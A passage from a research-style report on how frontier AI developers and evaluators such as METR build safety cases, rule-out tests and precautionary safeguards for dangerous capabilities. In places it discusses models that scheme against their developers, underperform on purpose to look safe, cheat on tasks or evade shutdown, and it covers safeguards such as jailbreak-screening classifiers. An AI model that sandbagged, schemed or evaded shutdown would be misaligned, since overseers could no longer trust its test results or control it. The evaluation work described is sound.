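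Apollo Research applied the method to scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. With co-authors from the UK institute and elsewhere, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(outcome | will scheme)

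If the factors were 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues thought any real numbers would very likely be miscalibrated, but the formula shows which factor each piece of evidence concerns. Testing whether a model can reason about deceiving its overseers concerns the first factor, and testing whether it can hack or copy itself concerns the last. Neither test helps estimate the middle factor, which depends on the model's goals.

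Balesni and colleagues also described a capability evaluation with every step made explicit. Testers would draw a graph of the relevant abilities and how they depend on one another, write tasks for each ability, estimate the probability that the model can do each task, and combine these estimates. In practice, testers usually drew no graph and assigned no probabilities. The graph distinguishes abilities that testers left out from abilities they included but did not test, a difference the word "coverage" can hide. Balesni and colleagues knew of no agreed procedure for showing that a graph included every relevant ability. Some abilities might become apparent only after millions of people had started using the model.

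### One "cannot" argument taken apart

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim until each part is specific enough to test.

One proposed safety case for cyberattacks excludes new kinds of attack, because nobody can test for them in advance, and divides familiar ones by attacker, method and target. Developers would test at least the easiest cases, because a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder ones. In the worked example, the attacker is a technically minded person without hacking expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity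 apprentice.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds no unacceptable risk from familiar attacks | Threat research, checked by outside experts | The developer has picked the right attackers, methods and targets |
| It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Its scores on puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws are below an apprentice's | A model that fails the puzzles cannot give that help (the step that needs a science of evaluation) |
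| It scored below the apprentice level | Results and independent review of them | Nobody made a serious error in running or reading the test |
| The score reflects what it can do | Records of prompting, tools and further training | Attackers have no better methods, and the model is not holding back |

Testers can do a lot to support the last two rows by repeating the runs, handing over the transcripts and showing how hard they tried. None of this supports the assumption in the second row, which is needed to infer a claim about attacks on a power station from a fact about puzzles.

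Goemans and colleagues suggested ways to support this kind of safety case. The puzzles could resemble the steps of a real attack. Researchers could measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet connection, so that the pass mark corresponds to a real difference in skill. They could also check how well people forecast a model's results in untested conditions. The experiments would still be imperfect because volunteers don't have an attacker's motives, and Goemans and colleagues said that a lack of reliable data on uplift made the safety case less credible. The Active Site laboratory trial supplied such data for biology and showed that quiz scores can be only loosely related to what beginners achieve.

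The template also lists "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One is commercial pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Another is that a state might own a private database of software flaws and train the model on better examples than the testers had. Even honest training can hide an ability. Balesni and colleagues gave the example of a model that solves hard physics problems best by simulating them. If testers train it only on exact mathematical derivations, it will simulate less often and may look weaker than it is.

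For new kinds of attack, the template replaces testing with monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This approach fails if the harm comes too quickly or the company is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

Each claim in the template is either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues considered a weakness. If a developer is 90% confident in each row of the table and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66% confident that the whole argument holds. The model might still be harmless even if the argument fails.

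This example no longer fits leading models, which can now find new exploits. The structure still works for any ability that models lack, and newer work has generalised it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, including some for systems that developers keep updating and for risks with no known true value to compare against. The templates show developers where a safety case needs evidence, but someone still has to run the experiments that link models' performance on puzzles to their ability to carry out attacks.

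### Predicting performance on new tasks

Testers would need fewer assumptions if they could predict how a model would do on an untested task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to make this possible by rating the demands of each question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. Researchers then use a model's results to estimate the level of demand it can handle on each scale. To predict whether it will answer a new question correctly, they compare the question's demands with the model's abilities and allow for how easily it could guess the answer.

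Unlike item response theory, this method does not need a stable population of test-takers, because the ratings come from written rubrics. The paper reports that the method predicts performance well on individual questions the predictor had not seen, including questions from new tasks and new benchmarks. Ordinary average scores had predicted this poorly.

The ratings also come from a model. A follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 of the dimensions and used the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions. This reduces the amount of testing, but a systematic error in GPT-4o's ratings would affect every prediction that relied on them.

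Predicting a model's answers to questions is also quite different from predicting danger. To apply the scales to a threat, someone would have to rate the demands of the dangerous task, which is easy to get wrong. In the Active Site trial, the organisers misjudged which laboratory steps beginners would find hard. The scales also describe a model that researchers have already tested, so they cannot predict what a model that has not yet been trained will be able to do.

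Forecasts of later models rely on trends, such as the one Ruan and colleagues found within families of models. Clymer and colleagues suggested extrapolating from training compute to support the claim that a model will stay harmless throughout its deployment window. Balesni and colleagues thought trends could also help catch a model that underperforms on purpose. Testers who examine models at regular steps of effective compute should investigate if a larger model suddenly does no better than its predecessor.

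Both uses require abilities to grow smoothly, and researchers disagree about how often they do. Some apparent jumps come from how testers score tasks. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, raising a model's reliability on each step from 50% to 90% raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.1% to 35%. To a tester who records only complete successes, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Balesni and colleagues thought real jumps could happen too. Forecasters' record since then is not reassuring, as a METR staff member's 2026 forecast of time horizons soon proved too low.

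### Weak tests in a strong format

Other industries have long had safety cases that looked better than they were. Clymer and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, who warned that safety cases often leave out important threats and that assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that assessors would look for ways the system could fail.

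AI companies have a particular reason to write flattering safety cases, because they want to release the models they are assessing. They also choose which threats to consider, which tasks to test and what counts as a pass, and they know more about the evidence than anyone who reads the safety case.

Clymer and colleagues proposed putting AI systems "on trial". A group of outside experts would write a risk case against the developer's safety case, the two sides would argue, and the regulator would decide. They suggested that regulators fund the risk case so that at least as much expertise went into it as into the safety case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", under which people may rely on a test only as far as the evidence supports. The paper warns that completing a documentation checklist cannot establish how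 far that is. It calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review, and all three conditions apply to dangerous capabilities.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's published risk assessments have undergone outside review, though no regulator or opposing side took part. In October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of autonomous sabotage that could lead to catastrophe. It shared unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

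A later review was much more critical of the evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 45%.

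Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it pointed out that people may give more reassuring answers in conversation than on a form. Anthropic also stated at the top of the survey that it was a main input to the company's decision about ASL-4.

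METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration, because a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of that evidence came from months of public use, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model.

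The review did lead to one correction. METR expected Anthropic to fix its account of the survey and dropped that complaint from an updated version of the review, but kept its objections to the survey's design.

By August 2026 Anthropic's argument looked more like a safety case. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report makes eight numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient", much like the first item on Barnett and Thiergart's list. Its limitations include the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can check the reasoning but can't easily tell what evidence the company left out. Anthropic could have vetoed this review and METR's review of the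 survey, but it allowed both and redacted nothing.

METR's employee-level access to Anthropic began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

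In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unpublished version, the company estimated a speed-up of just under twofold and thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

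Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were important redactions. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

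## When tests could no longer rule out danger, and developers turned to precaution

To argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, developers need a test that the model fails. During 2025 the leading models began to pass the tests that developers had relied on, first in biology and later in software and AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each responded by adding safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous.

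### Why a rule-out evaluation expires

In the May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic separated rule-out from rule-in evaluations. If a model fails a rule-out evaluation, testers can conclude that it is below a danger threshold. A rule-in evaluation has to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which requires reliable success on harder tasks and usually a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

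A rule-out evaluation works like a swimming test. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but a person who swims the length easily may or may not be able to cross it, and repeating the test won't show which.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence of danger as models in general improve. Suppose testers think a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and any model with the ability would pass the test. If only one in ten models without the ability would pass, a pass would raise that chance to about 71%. Once nine in ten would pass, it would raise the chance to only about 22%.

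The Virology Capabilities Test could still rank models after they passed the expert score, but it could no longer separate safe ones from dangerous ones. Expert virologists average 22.1% on its hardest format, and Anthropic counted the threshold as reached if a model matched them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models, had already done better, so Anthropic called the test saturated even though scores were still far from 100%. Scores kept rising, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 59% for Claude Opus 5.

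### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its main numerical tests for biology gave a mixed picture of Claude Opus 4:

| Test | Mark set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
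| Planning trial with volunteers | Gain of 2.8-fold or less acceptable, 5-fold or more a significant added risk | 2.53-fold |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of the 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
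| Designing DNA that evades screening | One workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| Four sets of laboratory questions from LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing plans to acquire a biological weapon. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. This gain of about 2.5-fold was below the 2.8-fold that Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant made critical errors. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the gain could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold at the extremes. The trial also could not have shown a 5-fold gain over the control group's average, since a perfect score would have been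 only four times that average.

Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold and that the company "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities". But it was confident that the model remained below the next level, ASL-4, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested at the same time, shows how much these decisions depended on judgement. The model scored 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, noting that it was below the rule-in threshold, but being below that threshold does not rule out danger. Other evidence supported the release. Deloitte's experts found the model similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the gain in the planning trial was 1.70-fold, although Anthropic had run that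 trial with an earlier and probably weaker version.

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them and might remove them if it did not. The company had anticipated the decision since Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had prepared for it. It called the step a precaution. But by its own account, its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so the safeguards were arguably compulsory once it could not make that finding for Claude Opus 4.

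Under the new safeguards, classifiers screened conversations for help with weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways round them. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that reliably extract long chains of dangerous instructions, but not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made it slower to copy such large files unnoticed.

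### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that could research the web, operate a browser and run code. Its High threshold in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports these results, among others:

- On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including GPT-4o, had already beaten the human average of 40%.
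- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On questions about knowledge that people usually gain from experience, it beat four in five of the experts with doctorates but fell short of the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four. OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5.

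Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

None of these results showed that the agent had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" of this but was taking a precautionary approach. It reasoned that earlier models had been on the cusp of High, so a series of improvements that each looked minor could take a model past the threshold. Anthropic had the same concern about one of its biology tests, which had no clear pass mark. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small changes hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold, and refused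 to treat a score similar to the previous model's as strong evidence of safety.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and added two layers of screening to all of its traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether each answer was safe to show. In OpenAI's tests, the first layer caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of what the second layer flagged in that set was harmless, so some legitimate researchers would probably lose answers they needed. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological threats and planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

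Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures, even though nobody could say for sure that it enabled severe harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology and used almost the same wording.

### Google's alert thresholds, August to November 2025

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels so that staff can investigate before a model reaches that level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company concluded that the model had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to count as an early warning. It needed further study to decide whether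 the model had reached the critical level, which it defined at the time as significantly assisting an attacker with few resources. In the meantime, it added filters, monitoring for misuse and account bans, and wrote an internal safety case for them.

After further study, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Of the three developers, only Google is on record as having settled the question it had left open. It found that its safeguards had been unnecessary by its own standard, but it kept precautionary measures in place for Gemini 3 Pro.

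The same report shows how a company can turn off an alert by changing its threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it stayed below the new alert threshold. In September, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to measure the additional harm it expected from a model, which it considered better calibrated to the real world than ability alone. There are good reasons for this change. Experts who tried to get useful help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mainly saved time and left out details an attacker would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which is more direct evidence than test scores. But because the test results and the threshold changed within the same few months, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the reassurance came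 from each.

Google's hacking tests became too easy even faster. In August, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the main set. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. By then, Google DeepMind had added 13 harder challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro could solve from start to finish. Harder challenges like these let developers rule out danger again, but only until models start to solve them. Gemini 3 Pro remained above the alert threshold for cyberattacks and below the critical level. The 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the same for that model, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents.

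### The tests of AI research run out

Tests could rule out the ability to automate AI research for a little longer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it wrote that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". The threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had just reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out. The company relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily to conclude that it was still below the threshold. None of them thought it could replace such a researcher.

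Anthropic expected the pattern to continue, with models soon solving every short, well-defined task that an expert can do but still struggling with work that takes weeks and involves other people. Nobody had an easy way to test the longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the tests in February 2026, and Anthropic again relied mainly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's wording.

By July 2026 the tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Claude Opus 5 beat the top human mark on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks. On one task it made code run 449 times as fast. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that the model was below its thresholds, but still published the scores so that readers could compare models. In the same system card it dropped CyberGym,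 a set of hacking tasks, because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

### Trials and expert judgement

Uplift trials were the most direct replacement for the biology tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people did basic procedures. Claude made no visible difference, and even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. The trial was too small to measure uplift, but it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that a lack of practical skill would stop beginners.

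Unlike quizzes, trials remain useful as models become more capable, because testers can still compare people with and without the model. But it is hard to decide how large a difference matters. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 system card that it did not know how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

For the next biological threshold, Anthropic paid more attention to the errors that remained. It found that Claude Opus 4.5 helped experts much more than earlier models did, but the experts' plans still contained critical errors that made them unworkable. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people who used that model in a virology trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Judging a model safe because its users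 still make critical errors is another way of ruling out danger, and it will stop working when they no longer make them.

Anthropic ran neither trials nor expert red teaming on Claude Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

### METR's argument from trend

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and asked whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous over the following six months. METR was concerned about two dangers, which were AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold and agents that could sustain themselves and evade shutdown. Its argument had three steps:

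1. The new model was on trend. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's.
2. The trend gave an upper limit. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates and starting points. It assumed that OpenAI might already have had models this good for 60 days, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.
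3. The limit was below the danger. METR thought most reasonable ways of extrapolating would stay under 20 hours, which it considered too low for either threat, especially since agents do worse on real work than on its tasks.

METR checked the first step in several ways. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, but neither change affected the conclusion.

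Step 2 looks less safe in hindsight. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, close to METR's worst case for April. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that a cautious extrapolation may leave little margin for error. METR had warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It also had only about eight months of experience forecasting from that trend.

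METR's task set could not have confirmed the 20-hour limit either. To find the highest score the tasks could support, METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task. Even this imaginary agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR would therefore have struggled to measure a model approaching the limit.

An argument from trend still has an advantage over a rule-out test because it applies to unfinished models. That matters for dangers that could arise inside a company before release.

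### Anthropic's argument from comparison

The reasoning for Claude Opus 5 was mostly comparative. If Mythos 5 is below a threshold, and Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5, then Opus 5 is below it too.

For biology, Anthropic had trouble with the second premise. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. On a task that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, it did better on average than three-quarters of 57 specialists, and one of its attempts beat all of them at predicting which sequences would perform best.

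Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design project and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts at different settings. One produced 17 designs and gave up part of the goal, and the other produced none and gave no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work.

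The failures give some evidence about long projects, which the automated tests don't cover. But there were only three runs, and the fault might disappear with a better prompt or in the final version of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale, and that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experts.

For AI research, the conclusion rested on two findings. Staff who had used Opus 5 every day did not think it was close to replacing them, and Anthropic's measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. On one of these measures, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scores were above the trend of earlier models, but Anthropic did not count this as a new acceleration because Mythos Preview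 had already departed from that trend.

Anthropic had described this frog-boiling problem a year earlier. Each model is compared with the one before, so what counted as a jump in April is normal by July. The first premise has a similar problem, because Anthropic cleared Mythos 5 on the same two grounds as Opus 5. A mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5 would carry over to every later model compared with it.

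One such starting point did change. In July Anthropic assessed the risk from misaligned behaviour by Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model seemed no worse than its predecessors. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the assessment to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The behaviour of models in those incidents changed a starting point that comparisons between models had left unchanged.

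### Whether precaution means the commitments worked

On a favourable reading, the commitments worked as intended. They required developers to show that a model was safe, which led developers to add safeguards when they could no longer show it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, took this view of ChatGPT agent in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for classifying the product as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

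Precaution also makes sense because weapons screening on a harmless model inconveniences some biologists, while releasing a dangerous model without screening could contribute to a catastrophe. Google released Deep Think with safeguards and later found that it hadn't needed them, which shows that unnecessary precaution is tolerable.

On a sceptical reading, the tests no longer decided anything. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* observed that the product performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released without a High rating. If similar scores can lead to different classifications, the classification depends on something other than the scores. OpenAI explained that small steps had added up, but it did not say at what point they would justify a High rating. The post also called OpenAI's security standard vague and suggested that outsiders could not check whether the company had met it.

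Anthropic later made the tests' reduced role explicit in the Opus 5 card, writing that exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary safeguards are already in place. It therefore treats new models as able to help with known biological weapons without settling whether they can.

Both readings fit the evidence for the first threshold, where safeguards were ready and fairly cheap. In 2025 the tests still prompted developers to act before they had proof, but gave them no way to find out whether the danger was real. A company that assumes the danger is real has to rely on its safeguards. The remaining uncertainty is then about how well those safeguards work, which requires different tests, such as measuring how much dangerous material OpenAI's second screening layer misses.

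Safeguards adopted as a precaution are also hard to remove. A developer would first have to rule out the danger, and models now score too high on the existing tests for those tests to do that. Unless someone builds a better test, the safeguards will stay in place whether or not a model needs them.

### The next threshold

The same approach is much harder to apply to the next level of danger, because developers can't adopt safeguards that haven't been designed. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic described an ASL-5 level of autonomy, at which a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company expected to need significantly stronger safeguards at that level but had not worked out what they would be.

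A model's ability to break into software is easier to demonstrate than some other dangers, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and a program checks the result. In 410 attempts each, Mythos 5 took full control 132 times, Opus 5 99 times, and Opus 4.8 twice. A test like this can show the danger directly, so a developer doesn't have to infer it from easier tasks.

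OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other models High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Under OpenAI's standard, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working exploits without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

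By September OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out the ability to concluding that a model had it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) described the model as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It still released the model broadly. The new restrictions included stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could not have released a model whose risk remained above Medium. So even a clear test result did not lead to the response that OpenAI had originally set for it.

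Anthropic chose more expensive precautions. In April 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much, and limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Such limits reduce a company's sales, and they work only as long as nobody steals the model's weights.

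Biology is likely to remain the hardest case, because nobody can run the equivalent of ExploitBench for a new pathogen. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Anthropic admitted that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4.5 as clearly as it would have liked. It did not fully understand who the attackers would be, which abilities they lacked or how a model's skills would translate into risk, partly because it had limited access to the information it needed.

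## The objection that testing the model tests the wrong thing

When tests could no longer show that leading models lacked dangerous abilities, developers began to screen conversations, ban accounts and limit who could use a model. These measures change the conditions in which people use a model, not its abilities. Some researchers had argued since 2023 that safety depends mainly on such conditions, so even a perfect test of a model could not settle whether it is safe to use. They call their approach sociotechnical because it treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system.

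### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known version of this objection is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only if a context is specified.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view through safety engineering. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), they recalled that engineers in hazardous industries used to check each part of a process for ways it could fail, then judge the whole process by the combined results. That approach suits a constrained process, but it fails where people and software can interact in many different ways.

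Applied to dangerous-capability evaluations, the argument runs:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, with what other tools and against what defences.
2. A test of the model alone observes none of these.
3. Such a test therefore cannot settle whether the model is safe.
4. Better elicitation, wider coverage and more careful statistics improve the test, but it remains a test of the model alone.
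5. A science of such tests therefore cannot settle whether a model is safe either.

Testing a model would be pointless if harm depended entirely on circumstances, but if harm depends on them only in part, tests supply some of the evidence needed for a judgement. The critics held the weaker view, that the dependence is partial. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that red teaming was not useless, and Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient".

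Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers, and used misinformation as their example:

- **Capability.** Testers check how often the system produces false statements.
- **Human interaction.** Researchers study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who they are and on whether the product labels its output clearly.
- **Systemic impact.** Researchers look for effects on a whole society, such as falling trust in the media, which also depend on whether the society has institutions that check facts.

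For biological weapons, a quiz about viruses belongs to the capability layer, and an uplift trial belongs mostly to the human interaction layer. The systemic layer would include how quickly a country could detect an outbreak and make a vaccine, which none of the tests described so far measured.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most belonged to the capability layer. Three-quarters tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video.

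*Under the radar* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum", because it depends on a product's users, its interface and the tools the model can reach. A business that builds on a model and trains it further may accidentally override its safety features. Some interviewees doubted that evaluations always changed what companies did.

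The institute ranked possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks came first, then investigating a particular model or company, and deciding whether a model may go on sale came last. If-then commitments rely on something close to that last use. The institute still wanted testing to continue, and it asked funders to support basic research on evaluation. It also wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases.

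### One phishing email, with and without its context

Suppose someone asks a model to write a short email, signed "Tom", telling Maria that the deadline for a bid has moved to four o'clock and asking her to check the figures on a linked page.

| What a judge knows | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the text | An ordinary office email |
| Tom is Maria's colleague, and the link leads to the bid | Harmless |
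| The sender is a stranger, and the link leads to a fake login page | Phishing |
| The sender is the same stranger, but Maria's company blocks the fake page | An attempt that fails |

The email is identical in every row, so anyone who grades only the model's output must give all four the same grade. Narayanan and Kapoor chose phishing for this reason. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. If one such request in 1,000 came from a fraudster, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users for each fraudster, and the fraudster could still write the email himself.

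Testers can still measure how persuasive the model's emails are, but how much the result matters depends on the defences. Suppose a fraudster writes 1,000 emails by hand, a filter stops 95% of them, and 10% of the people who receive one click the link, so five people click. If a model's emails persuade 11% instead, the expected number rises to only 5.5. But if the model also researches each target, and the fraudster can send 10,000 tailored emails with the same effort, the expected number rises to 55.

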